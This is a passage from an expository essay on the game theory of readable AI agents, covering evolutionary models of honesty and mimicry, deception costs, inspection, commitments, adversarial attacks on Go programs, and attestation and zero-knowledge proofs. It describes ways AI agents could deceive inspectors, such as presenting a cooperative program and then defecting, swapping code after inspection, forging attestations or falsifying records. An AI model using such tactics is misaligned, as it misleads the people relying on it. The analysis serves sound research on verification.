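Opaque agents can never meet this condition. If each agent is equally likely to take any partner for a cooperator, two constrained maximisers are no more likely to trust each other (probability p) than one is to trust a cheat (probability q), so p/q is at most 1. If agents are partly readable, so that p is 80 percent and q is 20 percent, constrained maximisers spread when they make up more than a fifth of the population and die out when they make up less.

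Being easy to read raises p, but an agent also needs to read others well to keep q low. A cooperative agent that everyone can read may do worse than a cheat if it can't tell who is cheating it.

### Why some cheats survive

In these formulas, reading others takes no effort. The economist Robert Frank studied what happens when it does. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) argues that a blush may be embarrassing when it exposes a lie, but being known to blush can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. Others can benefit from the blush only if they look for it.

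Suppose two honest agents earn 4 each when they deal with each other and two cheats earn 2 each. When a cheat deals with an honest agent, the cheat earns 6 and the honest agent earns nothing. An agent can pay 1 to scrutinise the others and find an honest partner. Honest agents that pay deal only with each other and keep 3. Those that don't pay take a partner at random and earn 4h on average, where h is the honest share of the population. The two options earn the same when h is 75 percent.

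1. At 74 percent honest, an honest agent expects 2.96 without scrutiny and 3 with it, so all honest agents pay. The cheats can deal only with each other and earn 2. Honest agents become more common.
2. At 76 percent, an honest agent expects 3.04 without scrutiny, so none of them pays. Cheats earn 5.04 on average, and they become more common.

The population therefore stays close to 75 percent honest. Near that point, honest agents earn about 3 whether nobody or everybody uses scrutiny, while cheats earn about 5 if nobody does and 2 if everybody does. The two types grow at the same rate if honest agents use scrutiny about two thirds of the time.

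If scrutiny costs c instead of 1, the honest share settles where 4h equals 4 − c, which is at 1 − c/4.

| Cost of scrutiny | Honest share |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 1.9 | 52.5% |
| More than 2 | 0% |

The share drops suddenly when scrutiny costs 2. Above that cost, honest agents that pay for scrutiny keep less than the 2 that cheats earn from each other, so honest agents do worse than cheats whether or not anyone scrutinises.

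An honest agent that others couldn't read would do badly in this population, because honest partners would turn it away whenever they scrutinised it. Competition therefore favours readable honest agents, but only while cheats are common enough to make scrutiny worthwhile. When agents don't scrutinise one another, readability brings no benefit, and an honest design that saved money by being harder to read would do slightly better.

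The example also assumes that an agent can find an honest partner at a cost of 1, however rare honest agents are. Suppose instead that it pays c for each candidate it examines, and that a share h of the population is honest. It then examines 1/h candidates on average to find an honest one, and keeps 4 − c/h. When c is 1, this is never more than the 4h it would expect from a random partner, so agents don't examine candidates and the cheats take over. When c is 0.36, honest agents settle at 90 percent of the population if they start above 18 percent, and die out if they start below it.

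The first honest agents therefore need a way to find each other. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues more generally that any account of how preferences evolve is incomplete unless it includes how preferences affect who deals with whom. A marketplace that sorted agents by type could let honest agents survive inspection costs that would otherwise wipe them out.

### Trust between clients and agents

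A 1998 paper by Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt, which *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* lists among the early studies, applied evolutionary models to the trust game. Trustworthy types can survive in this game if the player deciding whether to trust can detect them cheaply and reliably enough, but, as in Frank's model, they can't take over completely.

Suppose many clients like Alice deal with many agents like Bobble, each of which either is always honest or always steals. Clients know how common each type is but not which type they face. An inspection costs 7.

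| Share of thieves | What clients do | Which type spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7% | Trust without inspecting | Thieves |
| 7% to 72% | Inspect | Honest agents |
| Above 72% | Walk out | Neither |

The population settles at 7 percent thieves, the same rate at which Bobble's AI defected in the two-player game. Evolution can also move the population away from the equilibrium in which all clients walk out. Every agent earns nothing there, so neither type has an advantage and the mix can drift. If the share of thieves drifts below 72 percent, clients start inspecting and honest agents spread. The drift could take a very long time, though, and firms might give up on a market where no agent earns anything.

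### The secret handshake and its imitators

Agents can also recognise each other by a signal that doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. Arthur Robson studied such a signal, which he called a secret handshake, in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990).

Robson's main example is a coordination game. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. If everyone chooses B, an agent that switches to A alone gets nothing. Now suppose a few agents start to display a signal. They choose A with partners that also display it, and B with everyone else. If m is their share of the population, they earn 1 + m on average, while the others earn 1. The signallers therefore spread until everyone chooses A.

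An imitator gains nothing in this game. If it displays the signal and then chooses B, it gets nothing from the real signallers.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents can gain by faking a signal of cooperation. Suppose everyone defects until a few agents begin to display a signal and cooperate with anyone else who displays it. If m is their share of the population, they earn 1 + 2m on average, so they spread at first. But an agent that displays the signal and defects earns 1 + 4m, because it gets 5 from every real signaller it meets, while the real signaller gets 0. Once there are more than twice as many mimics as real signallers, the real ones earn less than agents that never displayed the signal, and they die out. Robson accordingly found that a population playing the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma could reach the better outcome only temporarily.

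Cooperation through a signal therefore lasts only until mimics arrive and spread. A new signal could restart cooperation, but it would fail in the same way. CliqueBot avoids this problem because the signal it looks for is the program's complete text, which a mimic can't copy without also copying the behaviour.

A signal that can exist without the behaviour needs something else to keep it honest. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows that signals can stay honest even when the two sides' interests conflict and honest agents spend nothing on them. An honest agent then doesn't need to do what a bank might do when it puts up an expensive building to show that it doesn't plan to disappear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a mimic gains at most 2 from each real signaller it meets, compared with being honest. If every false signal reduced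 its sender's payoff by more than 2, mimics would do worse than honest agents, who could display the signal for free.

### When others can see what an agent wants

Economists have asked the same question about preferences. In their models, an agent does whatever it prefers, given what it expects from its partner, but its success depends on its material payoff. A preference for keeping promises, for example, spreads if the agents that have it end up with more money. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) credits Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari with pioneering this approach in 1992.

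Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya worked out in 2007 how the results depend on whether agents can see each other's preferences.

- If agents always see them, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other outcome would do better for the population. Mutual defection can't last, because agents that recognise each other could cooperate among themselves while defecting against everyone else.
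- If agents never see them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is mutual defection.
- If agents nearly always or almost never see them, the results for outcomes without randomised choices are mostly the same as at the two extremes. However, even a tiny chance of seeing a partner's preferences can upset some inefficient equilibria that would be stable if preferences were completely hidden.

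In the coordination game, even a tiny chance that agents can see each other's preferences could matter. Suppose everyone chooses B, and agents see each other's preferences perfectly in 1 percent of meetings. New agents that choose A when they recognise each other, and B otherwise, earn 1 + 0.01m. They lose nothing in the other 99 percent of meetings, so they can spread, though very slowly.

It matters that the agents learn the truth in those few meetings. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria (those in which any player who switched strategy alone would do worse) remain stable, however often agents receive it. For AI agents, this suggests that a full inspection in one deal out of a hundred could do more to end a bad convention than a faint hint in every deal.

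These results are the best case for readable agents, but they assume that what agents see is accurate. Heller and Mohlin cite Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson's objection that the signals revealing preferences also evolve, so modellers can't simply assume that mimicry is impossible.

### When deception has a price

Heller and Mohlin let skill at deception evolve together with preferences. Each agent in their model has a level of sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two agents at different levels meet, the more sophisticated one may deceive the other. If it succeeds, the deceiver sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about the deceiver's next move. If it fails, or if the two agents are at the same level, each sees the other's preferences accurately.

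Whether cooperation can last depends on what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception. This is the smallest ratio, among cognitive levels above the lowest, of a level's cost to the probability that an agent at that level deceives one at the lowest. They prove that, in games where players can punish each other, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if an agent's gain from deviating is no greater than the effective cost of deception.

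In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that deceives a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Suppose only one higher level of skill is worth considering, and it lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5. If the agent deceives others 20 percent of the time, it gains 0.4 on average, which is less than 0.5, so cooperation is stable. If it deceives others 40 percent of the time, it gains 0.8 on average, and cooperation breaks down.

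After that, the population in this model never settles, even into mutual defection. In games where no two outcomes have the same payoffs, every stable state is efficient. A population of defectors is vulnerable to a secret handshake, because new agents at the same level can see each other's true preferences and cooperate.

Heller and Mohlin stress that this result depends heavily on a "seemingly mild" assumption, that agents at the same level always see each other accurately. The assumption is strong for AI agents, because two equally capable agents may both be very hard to read. Without it, mimics could undo the handshake, as they do in Robson's Prisoner's Dilemma.

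When cooperation is stable, all agents stay at the lowest level of sophistication. Nobody deceives anyone, so skill at deception would use up resources for no benefit. But in games of pure conflict such as rock, paper, scissors, Heller and Mohlin describe a population in which several levels coexist. The more sophisticated agents beat the simpler ones, but their winnings only make up for the resources their sophistication uses.

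The cost of deception may be much lower for AI than for the people and animals that inspired the model. Heller and Mohlin suggest that someone who practises deception has less time to develop other skills. But a firm that trains an agent to be better at writing code or negotiating may also make it somewhat better at deception, at no extra expense. If that skill were free, the effective cost of deception would be zero, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma would not be stable.

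Better inspection tools would help sustain cooperation. In the model, a single level of sophistication determines how well an agent reads others and how well it deceives them, but a firm could buy a tool that detects deception without making its own agent more deceptive. When the skill lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5, cooperation is stable as long as deception succeeds no more than a quarter of the time, so the tool would not have to catch every attempt.

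### Agents that firms copy and edit

Copying agents makes some obstacles in these models easier to overcome. A firm can release thousands of copies of a cooperative agent on the same day, which might put it above the threshold it needs to spread. Clients can also share the cost of inspecting a design. In Frank's example, if an inspection costs 1 and covers 100 deals, the cost per deal is 0.01 and the population settles at 99.75 percent honest. But this works only if the copies behave alike, and changing one copy's instructions could be enough to make it cheat.

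Dishonest agents can mimic honest ones more easily if their developers can edit them. Frank's blush is informative because a person can't easily lose their conscience and keep the blush. But Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that some developers release models that anyone can download and modify. A firm could use such a model to build a mimic deliberately, whereas biological mimics have to wait for the right mutation. It could keep the features that clients look for in an honest agent and change what the agent does when cheating is profitable.

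Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some mutant machines tend to multiply faster than the rest. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from properly working machines, the mutants spread in every stable equilibrium, until machines produce only machines and people have nothing to consume. The case is extreme, and its machines don't bargain or make promises. But it shows that competition can select for a trait no buyer wants when buyers can't see which machines have it.

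Clients who can't read an agent might rely on its record instead. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents may be able to erase or falsify their records. They cite work by Harry Pei in which players can manipulate their records. Cooperation based on those records always breaks down if the players are long-lived, but it sometimes survives if they live for a moderate time. Software can stay in use for as long as its owner wants, so clients may have more reason to inspect an AI agent than to trust its history.

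An artificial agent's earnings go to its principal, who also decides whether to keep using it. Someone who hires an agent to manage their savings will want it to be honest with them, because they would bear the loss if it stole, but they may be happy with an agent that cheats strangers on their behalf. Readability is therefore most likely to spread where the people an agent could harm also choose which agent to use, or can refuse to deal with it.

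Even then, a buyer's choice depends on which agents others have bought. Hadfield and Koh imagine one type of agent that works especially well with its own kind and another that does well by exploiting the first. These correspond to Robson's signallers and mimics. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that a developer could sell agents that are good at working together to keep prices high. Such agents would benefit from recognising each other, but the people buying from them would pay higher prices.

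Readable agents could also spread even if they earned no more than other agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may have to use approved platforms that require them to disclose information to other agents. Only designs that met this requirement could then compete, though firms would still gain by revealing as little as it allowed.

### When the readable agents are aggressive

Competition between readable agents doesn't always favour the cooperative ones. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal often gains by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal, and that principals can choose an AI agent's preferences far more freely than a person's. They warn that this could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys some of the value being bargained over. Stubbornness helps an agent only if the other side knows about it, so a stubborn agent has a reason to be easy to read.

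Suppose two agents have 10 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Ordinary agents split it evenly, but will accept 2 rather than lose the deal. Aggressive agents always insist on 8. If agents can read each other, an aggressive agent gets 8 from an ordinary one and nothing from another aggressive one. When a share a of the population is aggressive, the two types earn:

- Aggressive: 8(1 − a)
- Ordinary: 5(1 − a) + 2a

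These are equal when a is 60 percent. More than a third of negotiations then fail because both agents are aggressive, and every agent earns 3.2 on average.

If agents couldn't read each other and most were ordinary, an ordinary agent would ask for 5 in every encounter. Aggressive agents would never reach a deal, so they would die out and everyone left would earn 5.

The result of Dekel and his co-authors implies that the mix of ordinary and aggressive agents isn't stable if every kind of preference can appear. For example, a new type could split evenly with its own kind, demand 8 from ordinary agents and accept 2 from aggressive ones. It would earn about 4.4 while it was rare, so it would spread. But if developers offered only the ordinary and aggressive designs, the population would stay at 60 percent aggressive, and every agent would earn less than if none could be read.

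## What an agent loses by being read

An agent that lets others read its internal states may win their trust, or a larger share in a negotiation if they can see that it will bargain stubbornly. But a partner with this access can also learn what move the agent will make, the worst terms it will accept, or how to make it fail. Whether the agent gains overall depends on how much of this its partner can use against it.

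### When one side gains only at the other's expense

Kovařík and colleagues describe a guessing game in which being read can only hurt. A hider picks a whole number from 1 to N, and a seeker tries to guess it. If the guess is right, the hider pays the seeker 1. Otherwise, the seeker pays the hider 1. If N is 10 and neither player can inspect the other, the hider picks at random, the seeker is right one time in ten, and the hider gains 0.8 on average.

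Now suppose the seeker can pay to learn the number. Knowing it turns an average loss of 0.8 into a certain gain of 1, so the seeker would pay up to 1.8. At any lower price the seeker always inspects, and the hider loses 1 every time. The hider would therefore spend up to 1.8 to stay unreadable.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any such game, the option to inspect never leaves the inspector worse off or the inspected agent better off, whatever an inspection costs. The inspector can always ignore the option and play as before, so it gets at least its old payoff. The two payoffs add up to zero, or to less if the inspector pays for an inspection, so the inspected agent gets at most what it got before.

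The hider loses this much only because the inspection reveals its exact number. An inspection that revealed only the odds of each number would not harm it, just as revealing the odds of each move would not harm the robot that plays rock, paper, scissors by a random draw.

### A partnership that needs a secret

Inspection can also hurt both sides. In another example from the same paper, Alice proposes a joint business that would earn her and Bob 100 each. Bob would keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password, which Alice could try to guess. If she guessed correctly, she would end up with 200 and Bob with −10, because he passed up other opportunities in order to work with her. If she guessed wrong, she would go to jail, which is worth −999 to her.

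Bob chooses one of 456,976 possible passwords for the account, and Alice would have to be about 92 percent sure of it before guessing became worthwhile. She therefore leaves the account alone, and both get 100. But if she can learn the password for less than 100, she gains by learning it and stealing the money. Bob can predict this, so he declines to do business with her, and both get nothing. Alice would like to promise not to look, but Bob has no reason to believe her.

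In their later paper on robots that act partly at random, Kovařík and colleagues use passwords to prove that less revealing inspections are sometimes better for both sides. They take the game in which Alice can trust Bob's robot fully, partly or not at all, then let Bob opt out and give Alice a chance to guess his password.

If Alice can predict exactly what the robot will do, she can also predict the password. Bob then opts out, which is worse for both than if Alice had walked out. If she can see only the probabilities of the robot's actions, she can't predict a randomly drawn password, but she can still learn how likely the robot is to steal. The game then has an equilibrium in which both do better than if she walked out. In the version without the password, both did better when inspection revealed the robot's exact move.

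The cost of inspection can matter similarly. The earlier paper describes a game in which both sides profit only if inspection is neither free nor too expensive to use. Either side can refuse to play, and the deal would be unfair to the inspector if she never inspected and to the other side if she always did. An agent in that position would want inspection to be possible but not too easy.

### What a visible price limit costs

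An agent's price limit is a more ordinary secret. Suppose a selling agent's minimum price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The goods are worth 100 to the buyer, who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

If the buyer can't read the agent's minimum price, its best offer is 50. The agent would be more likely to accept a higher offer, but the buyer would keep less from each deal. An agent with a minimum of 20 gains 30 from the offer of 50. If the buyer can read that minimum, it offers 21, and the agent gains 1.

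| | Buyer can't read the limit | Buyer can read the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 50 | Just above the minimum |
| Chance of a deal | 50% | 100% |
| Seller's average gain | 12.5 | About 0 |
| Buyer's average gain | 25 | About 50 |
| Total | 37.5 | About 50 |

Reading the seller's minimum makes the market more efficient, because every worthwhile sale goes through. But the seller loses nearly all of its gain, so it has no reason to allow the reading. The buyer's average gain rises by 25, twice what the seller loses, so the buyer could compensate the seller. For example, under conditional disclosure, the buyer could first commit to giving the seller 40 percent of the difference between the minimum and 100. The seller would then gain 20 on average and the buyer 30.

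A seller whose limit is visible may still be able to change that limit. If its principal instructs it to refuse anything below 90, and the buyer can see that it will obey, the buyer's best offer is 91. The visible commitment then helps the seller, and the buyer would be better off not having read it.

### Threats and early commitments

Visible commitments can make threats credible too. Suppose an agent demands 30 from a firm and threatens to do 50 worth of damage if the firm refuses. Once the firm has refused, carrying out the threat would cost the agent 10 and gain it nothing, so a firm that can't read the agent's code has good reason to ignore the threat. But if the firm can see that the code will carry out the threat, it is better off paying 30 than losing 50.

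Kovařík and colleagues show with a small game that merely being able to inspect can hurt the inspector. Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice goes down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without inspection, Bob goes left, because left gives him a higher payoff whatever Alice does. Alice therefore goes down, which gives her 2 and Bob 1. If Bob knows that Alice will inspect his agent and make her best reply, he sends an agent that goes right. Alice then goes up, which gives her 1 and Bob 2. When inspection is free and optional, both outcomes are equilibria. When someone pays Alice to inspect, only the second remains.

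An agent that agrees to mutual reading therefore gives the other side a reason to bind itself to harsh terms, besides risking its own secrets. It can protect itself by binding itself first. If the firm visibly commits never to pay, an agent that reads this commitment gains nothing by threatening the firm. But each side has reason to commit early, when it knows least about the other. If both bind themselves before reading each other, the firm refuses to pay, the agent does the damage, and the firm ends up with −50 and the agent with −10.

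Agents can clash in this way even when they can read all of each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. The meeting takes place only if both pick the same time slot.

| What the assistants pick | First assistant gets | Second assistant gets |
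|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

The second assistant might run a program that gives way and picks slot 1 if the first assistant's code reads "always slot 1", and picks slot 2 otherwise. The first assistant does best against that program by submitting "always slot 1". If it thinks the second assistant will give way with probability y and will otherwise always pick slot 2, insisting on slot 1 earns it 3y on average. Conceding slot 2 earns it 1 for certain, so insisting is better if y is above one third. If both assistants reason like this, one always picks slot 1, the other always picks slot 2, and there is no meeting.

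DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé wrote the paper at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute in London. A researcher there, speaking personally, accepts that transparency lets agents reach efficient equilibria they couldn't reach otherwise. But this researcher and others at the institute are uncertain whether a marginal increase in transparency would help cooperation between AI systems overall. The examples above support that caution, because an agent can use a visible commitment either to keep a promise or to extort a payment.

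### Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

Agents that can read each other's code may also be able to reduce the harm from failed bargains. DiGiovanni and colleagues build on Oesterheld and Conitzer's idea of a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to both players' strategies that never leaves either player worse off and sometimes leaves at least one better off. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

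In the simplest version, each player submits a default program and a rule for renegotiating. If the defaults would produce a bad outcome and both rules specify the same improvement, the players adopt it. The two assistants could replace their clash over slots 1 and 2 with a meeting in slot 3, which gives each of them 1 instead of 0.

However, the players could now disagree about which improvement to choose. The paper's main construction deals with this by letting each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes.

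1. Each program checks whether the other follows the same template. If it doesn't, the program plays its default.
2. Both programs work out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. Each names the outcomes it would accept instead. All of them must be at least as good for both players as the default result. A program's set can depend on the rule by which the other program chooses its own set.
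4. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap, and it never picks one that both players could improve on within the overlap. If the sets don't overlap, both programs play their defaults.

An outcome is efficient if neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The paper guarantees that each player gets at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. For the assistants, the efficient outcomes are a meeting in slot 1, a meeting in slot 2, and lotteries between the two. The lowest payoff either assistant gets from these is 1, so each is sure of at least 1.

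A selfish player has a reason to accept this floor because the outcomes it adds to its set give the other player no reason to hold out for more. Each assistant adds only outcomes worth exactly 1 to the other and between 1 and 3 to itself, so the two sets always share the outcome where each gets 1. If the first assistant also offered a lottery worth 2 to each, the second might stop accepting a meeting in slot 1 in order to get the lottery.

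The theorem starts from any pair of programs that are each optimal given their owner's beliefs about the other, but that leave someone below the floor. Each player can add these outcomes to its set without lowering the payoff it expects. If both do so, both reach the floor. The beliefs don't have to be accurate, and the players don't have to agree on a particular bargain beforehand. The result does need several assumptions:

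- The players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and can recognise programs that follow the template.
- Each is certain that a program that never renegotiates won't treat it differently for being willing to.
- Each is certain that if it adds these outcomes to its set, the other will change its own set, if at all, only by adding some of the same outcomes.
- A player that expects the same payoff from a larger set and a smaller one chooses the larger.
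- The players share a rule for picking from the overlap, and adding outcomes that both like at least as much as the current pick never makes the result worse for either. They have to coordinate on such a rule, but have no conflict over which one to use.

The floor can also be very low. If two agents are dividing 10 and one could get everything, the worst efficient payoff for each is 0, which is no better than no deal. In the threat example, the floor is −30 for the firm and 0 for the agent, so the firm would lose no more than if it had paid, but the threat could still cost it 30. The paper proves that players sometimes have no incentive to go beyond the floor.

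The guarantee also takes the default programs as given, but renegotiation may make those programs more aggressive. Suppose the first assistant thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the second will give way. Without renegotiation, it concedes slot 2 and gets 1. With renegotiation, it can insist on slot 1 and expect 1.4, since it gets 3 if the second assistant gives way and 1 if it doesn't. If the second assistant insists on slot 2, it then gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got from the concession.

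The second assistant would therefore do better if it could show in advance that it never renegotiates, because the first would then concede. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open whether players would still use these programs when one of them moves first. Their model assumes that the players take part in a game between readable programs, so it can't show that agents would agree to be readable, but it does offer agents that already read each other a way to make being read less dangerous.

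### Weaknesses that a copy reveals

An opponent that can study an agent may find ways to make it fail. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights. An agent that lets others test a copy of it gives them much the same access.

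The researchers' first attacker used 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without searching ahead, by tricking it into ending games too early. They then gave KataGo a rule that prevented this mistake, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games.

A second attacker, trained against the protected version with about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones that it failed to defend. The table shows how often this attacker beat KataGo playing without the extra rule.

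| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 steps | 97.3% |
| 1 million steps | 82% |
| 10 million steps | 72% |

With 4,096 steps of search, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million steps, it needs more than an hour for each move, even on high-end consumer hardware. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, so it beats KataGo by exploiting KataGo's blind spots rather than by playing well.

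This kind of attack can work even against an agent that stays closed. Without further training, the attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from records of the attacker's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could develop an attack on an open program and then use it against a closed one. Staying closed therefore protects an agent less if competitors with similar designs open theirs.

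KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. A later version won all 50 test games against the original attacker, but after more training the attacker won 47 percent of its games against that version when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of defence and trained new attackers against each. In the results below, the defending program used 65,536 steps per move.

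| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the program usually beat the attackers it had trained against. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent as much compute as the program, won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 steps, but 4 percent when the program searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against a known attack but still difficult to defend against all possible ones.

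*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a network design that reduced the average success rate of the ring attack from 70 to 24 percent. The paper leaves other attacks to future work, so the result doesn't show how the design would perform against an attacker trained to beat it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Go is also a zero-sum game, whereas a client's agent negotiating a sale may have little to gain by making the other agent blunder. The attackers needed a great many practice games, and an owner could prevent that much practice by allowing a client only a few supervised tests. But the client would then learn less about whether the owner's agent is honest.

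Tseng and colleagues suggest another defence, which is to keep updating a program while attackers are learning to beat it. Their attackers, like those of Wang and colleagues, trained against fixed programs. This defence has a drawback for an agent that wants others to trust it, because the client's inspection no longer describes the agent once it has changed.

### Secrets that a buyer need not pay for

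An agent's internal state may also contain methods that its owner wants to sell. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. This is known as Arrow's disclosure paradox.

Suppose a trading method is equally likely to be worth 50 or nothing to a client. A client that can't examine it will pay at most 25. If the owner shows the method to prove that it is worth 50, the client can copy it and pay nothing. Patents and confidentiality agreements can help, but only if the owner can detect and prove copying.

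For an AI agent, this problem arises even when the client only wants to check that the agent is honest. Alice needs to know whether Bobble's AI will steal her savings, but reading its code to find out may also show her how it makes its profit. If she can use the same method herself, she can keep the whole $50,000 instead of paying Bobble half. Kovařík and colleagues mention trade secrets as a reason an agent might refuse to be simulated, and the same concern gives developers a motive to hide their models' reasoning.

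Bobble could try to show that its AI is honest without revealing its method, perhaps by using secure hardware that lets Alice test the AI without copying it. But even a small chance of a leak can matter, because a leak would also reduce Bobble's profits from later deals. Suppose Bobble would lose $1 million in future profits if its method became public. In the equilibrium where an inspection costs Alice $7,000, she inspects five times in six, and Bobble earns $25,000 per deal before counting losses from leaks. If each inspection has a 3 percent chance of leaking the method, the expected loss is also $25,000 per deal. If the risk is higher, Bobble would do better to keep its AI closed and lose Alice's business.

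## Whether an agent can prove that what it shows is what it runs

Bobble can win Alice's trust by showing her its AI's program only if that program is the one that will manage her savings. *Proof of Collusion*, an online essay on how cryptography might help AI systems cooperate, includes an objection along these lines from Nisan Stiennon. An AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if the other side does, presents it as its own source code, waits for the other side to cooperate, and then defects. The other side's proofs about the program are correct, but that program didn't make the AI's decision.

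An owner could also run the honest program during the inspection and replace it afterwards. Or the owner could keep it running but let something outside it override its decisions, such as a second program with access to the same bank account. An agent's logs can show that a program ran, but not that no other program ran beside it. A client who knew exactly how much computing power the agent had could make it use the surplus to solve hard puzzles with easily checked answers, leaving none for a second program. But an agent with hidden hardware, or a faster way of doing its ordinary work, would still have computing power left over.

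If faking takes no resources, dishonest owners will show the same code as honest ones. Alice then learns nothing from the code, as the theorem on undetectable changes implies, so Bobble has no reason to spend resources on showing it.

A check on authenticity doesn't have to be perfect, though. As with careless inspections, Bobble stays honest if Alice always checks and the check exposes a swapped program at least five times in six. If Bobble also lost a $350,000 deposit whenever the check exposed a swap, a check that worked a quarter of the time would be enough.

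### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is technical evidence that a particular program is the one running. It usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that the machine's operator can't read or alter. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how this works on recent Intel and Nvidia chips. In outline:

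1. The machine loads the program into the sealed area, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if any part of the program changes.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program she inspected.

If the program checks the fingerprint of the model's weights before loading them, the same evidence covers the model.

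This takes little extra computing time. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that running a language model this way reduced its output by 1 to 3 percent on well-configured machines and by 30 to 40 percent on badly configured ones. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4 to 8 percent on an older Nvidia chip. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a full attestation of the processor and graphics chip takes about 1.2 seconds.

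Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the system was secure. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment can forge attestations. SecurityWeek reports that the weakness also affects Nvidia's secure graphics chips. This matters because the agent's owner, whose honesty is in question, may have the easiest access to the machine.

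Bobble could instead run its AI in a data centre that belongs to someone else. But ordinary attestation doesn't show who has custody of the machine. *Physical integrity*, whose author works for a company that builds on this hardware, describes an Intel scheme in which a data centre signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. Alice would then have to trust the data centre as well as the chip maker. Several data centres could run the same program, so that a single honest one would expose any altered result. But each of them would hold Bobble's secrets, so adding data centres would also raise the risk of a leak.

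Even a genuine attestation covers only the program, not the information it receives. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that secure hardware can confirm which website data came from, but not whether the data is correct. An owner could therefore run the attested program and feed it false prices. The owner could also use another program to move the money, unless the program inside the secure hardware creates the only key that authorises transfers and never releases it.

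### Proving that a model produced an output

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. Bobble could use one to prove that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights secret. Xia, Xu and Wang explain the main steps in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

1. The owner publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which commits it to them.
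2. It runs the model on the client's input and expresses every step of the calculation as an equation in whole-number arithmetic.
3. It produces a proof that it knows numbers satisfying all the equations, and that the weights among them match the fingerprint.
4. The client checks the proof. She also checks that the fingerprint belongs to the model the owner announced, a step that *NanoZK* (2026) lists explicitly.

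The client can check the result quickly because she doesn't repeat the calculation. A neural network's work is mostly adding up products, and a method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of questions. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In each round the client sends a random number the owner couldn't have predicted, so an owner who started from a false total would almost certainly give a wrong answer at some point.

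Producing the proof takes much longer. Xia and colleagues collected the following results, which come from different machines and aren't directly comparable. A token is a word or part of a word.

| What the owner proves | Model size (parameters) | Speed of proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | About 13 minutes |
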